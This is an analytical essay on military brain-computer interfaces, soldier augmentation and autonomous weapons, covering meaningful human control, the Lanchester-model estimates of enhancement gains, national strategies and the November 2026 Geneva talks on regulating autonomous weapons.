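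An army might reply that it can't accept the delay. Koecke answers that if reactive interfaces were unlawful, the enemy couldn't use them either, so neither side would fall behind. Koecke also argues that an army that speeds up a battle by using Mode B can't then use that speed as its excuse.

These arguments have gaps. A version of Mode B that pooled several people's brain signals, as in the experiment Noll described, might spot more targets than a single soldier in Mode A, though it would be no better at weighing civilian harm. An enemy might also break the rule, or obey it and use fast software instead, but such software gives an army less reason to connect a soldier to the gun.

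Koecke acknowledges a more serious objection, that precautions may belong to the law on individual attacks and not to the review of a weapon. In that case, an army could lawfully develop and buy Mode B, and its commanders would have to take precautions when using it. Her conclusion is therefore most convincing for a gun aimed at people near civilians. A version that fired only at missiles over an empty sea would raise fewer legal problems, but a ship's automatic gun can already do that.

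### The missing veto

To apply her standard, Koecke uses a model by the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who drew together other writers' accounts of human control. It has three elements:

- *Awareness.* The soldier understands the mission and the interface, and knows from simulations when his unconscious responses tend to be wrong.
- *Weaponeering.* He can judge whether the interface suits the situation, and leave it off if it doesn't.
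- *Context control.* During the operation he can change the weapon's limits, such as the number of targets it may shoot in a given time, and can call off an attack.

Mode B meets the first two. The soldier can also change the limits, but he cannot call off a shot, because the gun fires at the earliest sign that he has recognised a target. Koecke concludes that the soldier lacks meaningful control and that the system therefore violates the rules on distinction and proportionality.

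A designer could try to solve this by making the gun wait one second after the brain's response. The soldier could then veto the shot, but one second is too short to find out why the man was firing, so the veto would be of limited use.

Trained soldiers raise a similar difficulty. Koecke accepts that people in combat don't reason through every shot, and that the law allows them a fairly broad margin of judgement. Suppose a soldier clearing a building pulls the trigger 600 milliseconds after a figure appears. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to cancel a movement they are preparing, so he can change his mind until about 400 milliseconds. If Mode B fires at 300 milliseconds, the ordinary soldier has only a tenth of a second longer to change his mind, which is too little time for anyone to weigh civilian harm.

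The veto therefore distinguishes Mode B from ordinary shooting less than Koecke suggests. The reason for haste distinguishes them better. The soldier in the building may die if he hesitates, while the operator of the vehicle is elsewhere and usually risks losing only a machine. She may have to hurry too if other soldiers' lives depend on the vehicle, but Mode B would make snap judgements the normal way to choose every target. Koecke rightly says, in discussing precautions, that an operator who can safely take longer should do so.

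It would also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful shot in Mode B. In 2019, Afina called for research into how such interfaces would affect the mental element of war crimes, meaning what the accused intended and knew. If the gun killed the goatherd, the soldier would not have formed an intention to attack him at that moment. Prosecutors might look instead at the commander who chose to use Mode B there, but they would still have to prove intent. Noll argues that the law on responsibility assumes the thinking behind an attack happens in one person.

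Gielas suggests that recordings of brain activity could help investigators by showing whether a soldier was overloaded when he fired. She also warns that constant recording would intrude on soldiers' private thoughts and that armed forces could misuse the data. In Mode B, a recording might show that the soldier's brain responded to the goatherd, but not that he decided to shoot him.

### A reactive interface that doesn't fire

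A reactive interface could flag an image and leave the decision to the operator. This design would pass Koecke's test, because the brain's first response would start a check rather than an attack. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe programmes funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that used brain signals to speed up image analysis and threat detection.

The interface would save time on searching. Suppose an operator has 100 images, three of which show possible targets. If she looks at each image for one second and then checks each possible target for 20 seconds, she needs 160 seconds. With the interface, she could view the images at four a second, in 25 seconds. If it wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless images, she would have about 13 to look at again for a second each, then the three 20-second checks. The total would be 98 seconds, almost 40 per cent less.

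The time saved depends on how quickly she can dismiss the false flags. If each of the 13 needed a proper check, the total would rise to 285 seconds, and she would have done better without the interface. She would also have no reason to return to a target that the interface had failed to flag. But false alarms need not be a serious problem. In field tests, one of DARPA's systems gave about five an hour, which she could check in less than two minutes.

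The pilot would gain little from this, because her drones' software already does the searching.

A reactive interface might help the pilot more if it were used to stop attacks. People's brains produce a distinctive signal when they see a machine make a mistake. Gielas reports that researchers have used such signals to correct robots and AI systems in early experiments. If a drone marked an airliner as hostile, the pilot's brain might react before she could reach a switch, and the interface could make the drone hold fire until she had looked again. The interface would act without her conscious decision, as Mode B does, but it could only prevent an attack.

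False alarms would limit this use too. At one proposal every two seconds, she sees 30 a minute. If the interface wrongly stopped a tenth of them, three needless 20-second checks would take up the whole minute. The interface would also miss any mistake she had no time to perceive. The brake would therefore work best on drones that a designer had already slowed down.

### When AI sends information back

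Lubell and Al-Khateeb consider interfaces that also carry information into the brain. In one example, an AI system analyses what a soldier's eyes have captured, finds a threat that he hasn't consciously noticed and alerts his brain directly. They compare the alert to a comrade shouting "enemy to your left". The soldier might turn and fire by instinct.

A soldier who hears a shout knows it comes from someone else, but Lubell and Al-Khateeb share Enemark's worry that the soldier might mistake the machine's information for his own thoughts. They add that armed forces would buy such a system to speed up reactions, so it is unrealistic to expect soldiers to question it before they act. The soldier would be in the loop only "technically". Lubell and Al-Khateeb call for research into whether people can recognise information that comes from the AI, and for training to help them do so.

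Other interfaces would adjust the soldier's state of mind. A *closed-loop* device records brain activity, uses AI to detect a state such as anxiety or mental overload, and stimulates the brain to correct it. Kamienski writes in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* that doctors already use such implants to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. He thinks such a device couldn't give soldiers new goals, but might narrow the options they consider without their noticing. He compares it to autocorrect, which sometimes changes what a person meant to write before they notice. The device would work below awareness, unlike coffee or other stimulants, whose effects people can usually feel.

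Kamienski cites reports from patients with deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver current to the brain. Some said they felt "like a machine" or an "electric doll", as if their actions were no longer fully their own. These reports show that an implant can change a person's *sense of agency*, the feeling of starting and controlling one's own actions. But the reports come from people being treated for illness, and Kamienski doesn't say how common the feeling was.

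The patients in these reports felt that their actions belonged to someone else, so they knew that something was wrong, whereas Enemark fears that a pilot would notice nothing. A soldier who felt like a machine could report it and ask a doctor to switch off the device, but one who felt normal would have no reason to. Asking soldiers whether they feel in control would therefore be a poor safety test. A better test would be to send false information through the interface and count how often they acted on it.

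People defer to AI even when they know it is the source of the advice. Kamienski describes a study by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 per cent of the time. The participants were not choosing targets, and a trained officer might be more careful. But if the software were wrong about one target in ten and the officer caught only a fifth of its mistakes, eight of every 100 decisions would be wrong. An interface that hid the source of the advice could make this worse.

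A commander who could adjust a soldier's brain would take on more responsibility. Lubell and Al-Khateeb think using an interface to change a soldier's actions may be equivalent to giving a direct order, and could reduce the soldier's guilt. Even a commander who only received data from soldiers' brains might find it harder to claim she had not known a crime was coming. UNIDIR regards remote control of soldiers' behaviour as one of the more speculative uses of the technology.

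Gielas opposes a general ban on military interfaces because it could hold back medical research. She points to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned a narrow class of weapon but not other lasers. A similar rule for interfaces might ban invasive devices or direct control of weapons. A ban on invasive devices would not cover a version of Mode B that used a removable cap, and a ban on all direct control would also forbid Mode A. A narrower rule could forbid any weapon that uses a brain response to trigger an attack before the user has had time to reconsider.

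The table compares the designs against the usual conditions for meaningful human control, assuming that the operator is rested and the interface works as designed.

| Design | Accurate information | Time to use it | Power to intervene | Someone answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, fires on an imagined button press | As good as her display | As much as the situation allows | Yes, if misreadings are very rare | The operator, unless the program misread her |
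| Reactive, fires on the brain's response | As good as her display, but she can't weigh it first | None | Only by disconnecting beforehand | Doubtful for the operator; possibly the commander who chose the design |
| Reactive, flags images for a conscious check | Good for flagged images, but she may overlook others | Enough, if the flags don't come too fast | Yes | The operator |
| Reactive, can only hold fire | As good as her display | Depends on the drones' pace and the number of false stops | Yes, with an extra way to stop an attack | The operator, or whoever let the drones attack without approval |
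| Two-way, sends AI assessments into the brain | More of it, but she may not know its source | Little, if the aim is a faster reaction | Yes in principle, but she may see no reason to use it | Disputed between the operator, her commander and the designers |
| Closed-loop, adjusts her state of mind | As good as her display, but she may not know how the device has affected her judgement | Unchanged | Yes, but the device may change how readily she uses it | The operator, and her commander if he controls the device |

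## Whether competition pushes states toward augmentation or autonomy

An air force that accepted every objection to brain–computer interfaces might still buy them if it expected to lose to a rival that had them. The British and German planners wrote in 2021 that national interest might dictate the use of augmentation. The argument is that when a rival makes its weapons faster, the slower side no longer has time to wait for a person to approve each attack, so it must either make that person faster or let its weapons attack without approval.

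Speed alone favours removing the human operator over augmenting her. Suppose two air forces are hunting each other's drones, and whichever identifies and attacks first wins. One side's pilot takes 20 seconds to check and approve an attack, or 19 with an interface that reads her command. The interface changes the result only if the rival takes between 19 and 20 seconds. Software that attacks without approval would beat any rival that still waits for a person.

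A state therefore needs some other reason to augment the pilot. It may believe that the law or its voters require a human decision, or that its software makes too many mistakes. Mistakes matter in a competition too, because an air force gains little from faster decisions if they lead it to shoot down its own aircraft. But the software's mistakes are a reason for augmentation only if augmented operators catch more of them than unaugmented operators do, and the trials of drugs and brain stimulation did not test that.

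### How much an enhanced enemy would gain

In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied whether an enemy could threaten the United States by enhancing its troops. The group's findings, presented in *Human Performance* (Williams, 2008), are based partly on a model of battle that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916.

In the model, each side loses troops at a rate that depends on how many enemies it faces and how effective they are. If the two sides have *A* and *B* troops with effectiveness *a* and *b*, then d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. The model squares troop numbers but not effectiveness, because a larger force both does more damage and takes longer to wear down. Making troops 16 per cent more effective therefore helps about as much as having 8 per cent more of them.

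Suppose the two sides start with equal numbers and *A*'s troops are four times as effective as *B*'s. *A* wipes out *B* and loses 13.4 per cent of its force. If *B* then enhances its troops enough to reduce *A*'s advantage from 4 to 3.8, *A* still wins, and its losses rise by less than one soldier in every hundred, to 14.2 per cent.

Williams suggests that people expect more from enhancement because they think of sport. Olympic athletes all perform far above average, so a small improvement can take one of them past many rivals. East Germany used drugs in this way to compete with countries with at least ten times its population. The JASON group thinks even special forces differ from Olympic athletes, because they seldom fight an equally elite opponent on equal terms.

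This reassurance depends on the United States already having a large advantage. Under the same equations, a small improvement is decisive if the two sides start exactly equal. A side that becomes 5 per cent more effective wipes out the other and keeps 22 per cent of its own troops. An even match is closer to what American planners fear from China, and two fighter pilots trying to shoot first resemble Olympic rivals more than two armies do. Real forces usually retreat long before they are wiped out, so the model exaggerates the effect.

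Even between equals, though, the other side could cancel a 5 per cent improvement with 2.5 per cent more troops. If the 24 per cent gain in the Air Force's multitasking trial somehow carried over to a whole force of drones, a rival could match it with 11 per cent more drones. The rival could use the extra drones only if its operators could keep up, or if it stopped requiring their approval. A state that reasons this way will be tempted to buy more machines and require less human supervision of them.

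The JASON group made an exception for sleep. It extended the model so that a side's losses are proportional to 1/[(1 − *s*)² tanh(*s*/*n*)], where *s* is the share of the day its troops sleep and *n* is the share they need. The first factor is there because sleeping troops can't fight, and the second because tired troops fight badly. Williams reports that reducing the need for sleep from eight hours to six would cut losses by 23 per cent, although the group's formula gives about 17. Soldiers who needed less than two hours, as giraffes do, would suffer about half the losses, and the enemy would need roughly 40 per cent more troops to compensate.

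The group thought such a breakthrough unlikely. The drugs and devices that armed forces have tried since then can delay some effects of lost sleep for hours, but they don't remove the need for sleep. Gains on laboratory tests may also shrink in the field. The group cites a trial on 68 US Navy SEALs who had trained for 72 hours with almost no sleep. The share of targets they missed had risen from about 3 per cent to 35 per cent. Caffeine greatly improved their scores on some alertness tests but improved their shooting only slightly.

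The group found that brain–computer interfaces worn on the head sent only tens of bits a minute and were far inferior to ordinary controls. Implants have improved greatly since 2008, but even Neuralink's was slightly slower than a mouse in 2024. The group saw no serious immediate threat from any kind of enhancement. It advised the United States to watch its rivals' research, especially on sleep, and to train analysts who could tell a real advance from an exaggerated one.

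### The case for keeping up with China

The Belfer Center's 2025 report advises the US government to treat augmentation as a domain of defence on a par with cyber and space, spend more on brain interfaces, exoskeletons and gene therapies, and set up a White House initiative to coordinate the work. "Delay is not neutrality; delay is decline," it warns. The report gives the views of its three authors, not Harvard's.

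They think the United States leads in the basic science but wastes its lead because no single office is responsible for taking a device from the laboratory to the troops. They say China connects its universities, companies and military institutes under one plan and worries less about ethics. Russia is behind both, though it may be more willing to give its soldiers risky drugs.

The Belfer Center's evidence doesn't fully support its warning that China could lead the world in biological enhancement by 2030. The warning closely matches the title of a 2019 US Army blog post that the Center cites. The Center writes that Chinese institutes are "reportedly" working on gene editing and brain interfaces for soldiers. It puts the budget of China's national brain-science project at between $0.5 billion and $7 billion, a range too wide to show whether China is ahead. Its examples of enhanced Chinese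 units, such as special forces with genes edited for night vision, are hypothetical.

China may be doing more to enhance its soldiers than outsiders know. The Belfer Center points out that such laboratory work is hard to monitor, which also makes a treaty hard to verify. But if American planners treated secrecy as a reason to expect the worst, they would have to fear Chinese enhancement whatever China was doing.

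The report recognises the danger of a security dilemma, in which each side arms itself out of fear and so gives the other more to fear. It also mentions that rivals might respond to enhanced American troops by investing more in autonomous weapons, or in devices that jam brain interfaces. If they did, an American programme to help people keep up with machines would give rivals another reason to build faster ones.

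### Where the pressure comes from

*Embodied digital warfare* (Ruppert and Bork-Hüffer, 2025) accepts that an "arms race" over the human body is growing and that debates about autonomous weapons neglect it, but questions how military planners describe that race. It presents the British and German study as an example of something more troubling than a response to foreign threats. It argues that planners say they are keeping the human in the loop while the technology re-engineers vulnerable soldiers' bodies to serve the politics of war. The paper calls this "authoritarian appropriation", applying a word that the Belfer Center uses for China and Russia to a practice that two democracies are considering.

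Their criticism suggests that planners partly create the pressure they describe. Once a planner treats the pilot's slowness as the problem, augmenting her looks like the obvious solution, and slowing the drones or giving her fewer of them looks like giving up an advantage. A Chinese planner could also quote the Belfer Center's report to justify a larger Chinese programme. But some of the pressure doesn't depend on how planners describe the problem. An air force can choose how many drones to give one pilot, but a frigate's crew has at most 30 seconds to stop a fast missile that comes over the horizon.

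Dengg (2025), in *ICARUS' WINGS*, a volume from Austria's National Defence Academy, identifies a shortage of soldiers as another source of pressure. Complicated weapons take longer to learn, ageing populations have fewer people fit to serve, and the public is less willing to accept casualties. In Dengg's account, armed forces could respond by replacing troops with autonomous weapons or by using human enhancement to get more out of those who remain. The volume states that its articles do not give the defence ministry's opinion, though readers sometimes take it for an official Austrian assessment.

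A shortage of people also favours machines, at least for supervisory work. A drone can take over a soldier's whole job, but an enhanced operator can replace a missing colleague only by doing the work of two people. No drug or device tested so far comes close to doubling an operator's output.

Dengg nevertheless expects global power to shift towards whoever leads in enhancement. He quotes the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, who warned in 2017 that scientists might one day create a soldier who fights without fear or pain, which could be "more terrifying than a nuclear bomb". Dengg infers that Putin was toying with the idea. The Belfer Center thinks he may instead have wanted international rules to restrain a race in which Russia was behind. One remark is not enough to tell which reading is right, and it is weak evidence for a Russian programme.

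### What governments are planning and buying

Germany offers the clearest comparison, because its defence planning office helped write the 2021 study in favour of augmentation. In April 2026 Germany's chief of defence approved the country's first military strategy. The public part, the German Federal Ministry of Defence's *The overall concept of military defence* (2026), predicts that Russia will use artificial intelligence and autonomous systems "without restraint". It recognises that automation speeds up operations and reduces human influence over them. It says that "humans remain central", but that Germany must become faster by using automation and autonomous capabilities responsibly.

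The public version of the German Federal Ministry of Defence's strategy never mentions enhancing soldiers. The ministry wants artificial intelligence to help staff handle large amounts of data, and large numbers of cheap systems to support its expensive ones. It plans to address its personnel shortage mainly by recruiting, to reach at least 460,000 active and reserve personnel by 2035. The full strategy is secret and may discuss enhancement, but if the ministry expected augmentation to keep its people central, it would probably have said so in a published plan that runs to 2039 and beyond.

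The United States is also moving toward autonomy. It has ordered its first drone wingmen, and its new targeting doctrine describes future software that would start actions while people monitor them. Augmentation has no comparable programme. Stimulants have been in service for decades, but brain stimulation is still in trials, and most military work on brain interfaces is still in laboratories.

Public budgets don't allow an exact comparison. The Pentagon asked for $1.3 billion for biotechnology in the 2023 financial year, according to a Belfer Center report, but gave no total for 2024. Much of biotechnology has nothing to do with operators, so the amount for improving their thinking must be much smaller. According to the same report, DARPA devoted less than 4 per cent of its 2024 budget to biotechnology. The footnote for that figure cites a 2022 White House document, so the percentage is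 best treated as approximate. The figures do show that the United States pays for augmentation mostly as research, while it has begun to buy autonomous aircraft for use.

Britain has gone slightly beyond publishing studies on augmentation. In 2021 its Defence and Security Accelerator, which funds new military technology, held competitions for safe and ethical augmentation prototypes, though this is still far from equipping a squadron.

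NATO adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement in 2024. The passage that Dengg quotes concerns defense against adversaries who might enhance their own forces or exploit the weaknesses of allied ones. NATO can guard against both without augmenting its operators, for example by learning to jam an enemy's interfaces and keeping its own soldiers' medical data secret.

None of this proves that governments compared augmentation with autonomy and rejected augmentation. Drones may simply be closer to ready. But a state that feels pressed for time will usually buy what is ready, and the British and German planners did not expect two-way brain interfaces before 2050.

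### The Geneva conference of November 2026

A treaty could limit how far this competition goes. Members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026).

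Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Russian objections about procedure also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

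They gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement" and saying a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states had supported a UN resolution in October calling for negotiations.

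Competition does not force every government to resist limits on autonomous weapons, and countries' positions don't simply reflect how much military pressure they are under. Ukraine, which was at war and using autonomous technology, was among the states that supported or were willing to accept a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's reporting. The United States faced no comparable threat and opposed binding rules. Ukraine may have expected a treaty to restrain Russia more than itself, or may have thought its own weapons would comply.

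A treaty's terms would also affect whether states choose augmentation or autonomy. If the treaty required a person to approve each attack, states could no longer save time by removing the pilot, and would have more reason to try to speed her up. If it required only that commanders limit a weapon's targets, area and duration beforehand, states would have little reason to augment her. A strict rule on human control could therefore encourage augmentation, unless it also covered the condition of the person in control.

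### Whether any rule covers the operator's condition

The main proposals focus on the weapon. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would also ban any that people cannot meaningfully control. Neither proposal specifies whether a pilot who has taken modafinil, or who receives the drone's assessment through an implant, has meaningful control.

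American policy leaves the same question open. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment", which concerns how much judgment people exercise, not their condition when they exercise it. In June 2026, President Trump ordered yearly reviews of the directive, and officials could use them to address the operator's condition.

The Belfer Center proposes that the United States and its allies agree on ethical limits for augmentation. The limits would ban experiments without consent, genetic changes that soldiers could pass on to their children, and permanent augmentations that nobody has a plan to reverse. These limits would protect soldiers, but they would not help a commander determine whether an augmented soldier's approval of an attack still counted as a human decision.

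A 2020 opinion on augmented soldiers, published by the defence ethics committee of France's armed forces ministry and quoted by the Belfer Center, comes much closer. Under one guideline, the armed forces are to prohibit any cognitive augmentation that would affect "the free will they must have in firing action". The guideline is not a treaty or a rule about autonomous weapons, but it makes the lawfulness of a decision to fire depend partly on what has been done to the person who makes it.

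The guideline would clearly exclude an interface that fires a weapon when the soldier's brain responds to a target, before the soldier has made a decision. It would probably also exclude one that led a pilot to mistake the drone's assessment for her own thought. It would be harder to apply to modafinil, which may make a tired pilot overconfident but leaves her free to refuse. And it would allow an air force to give an unaugmented pilot two seconds for each target, because her will would still be free, even though she would have no time to exercise it.
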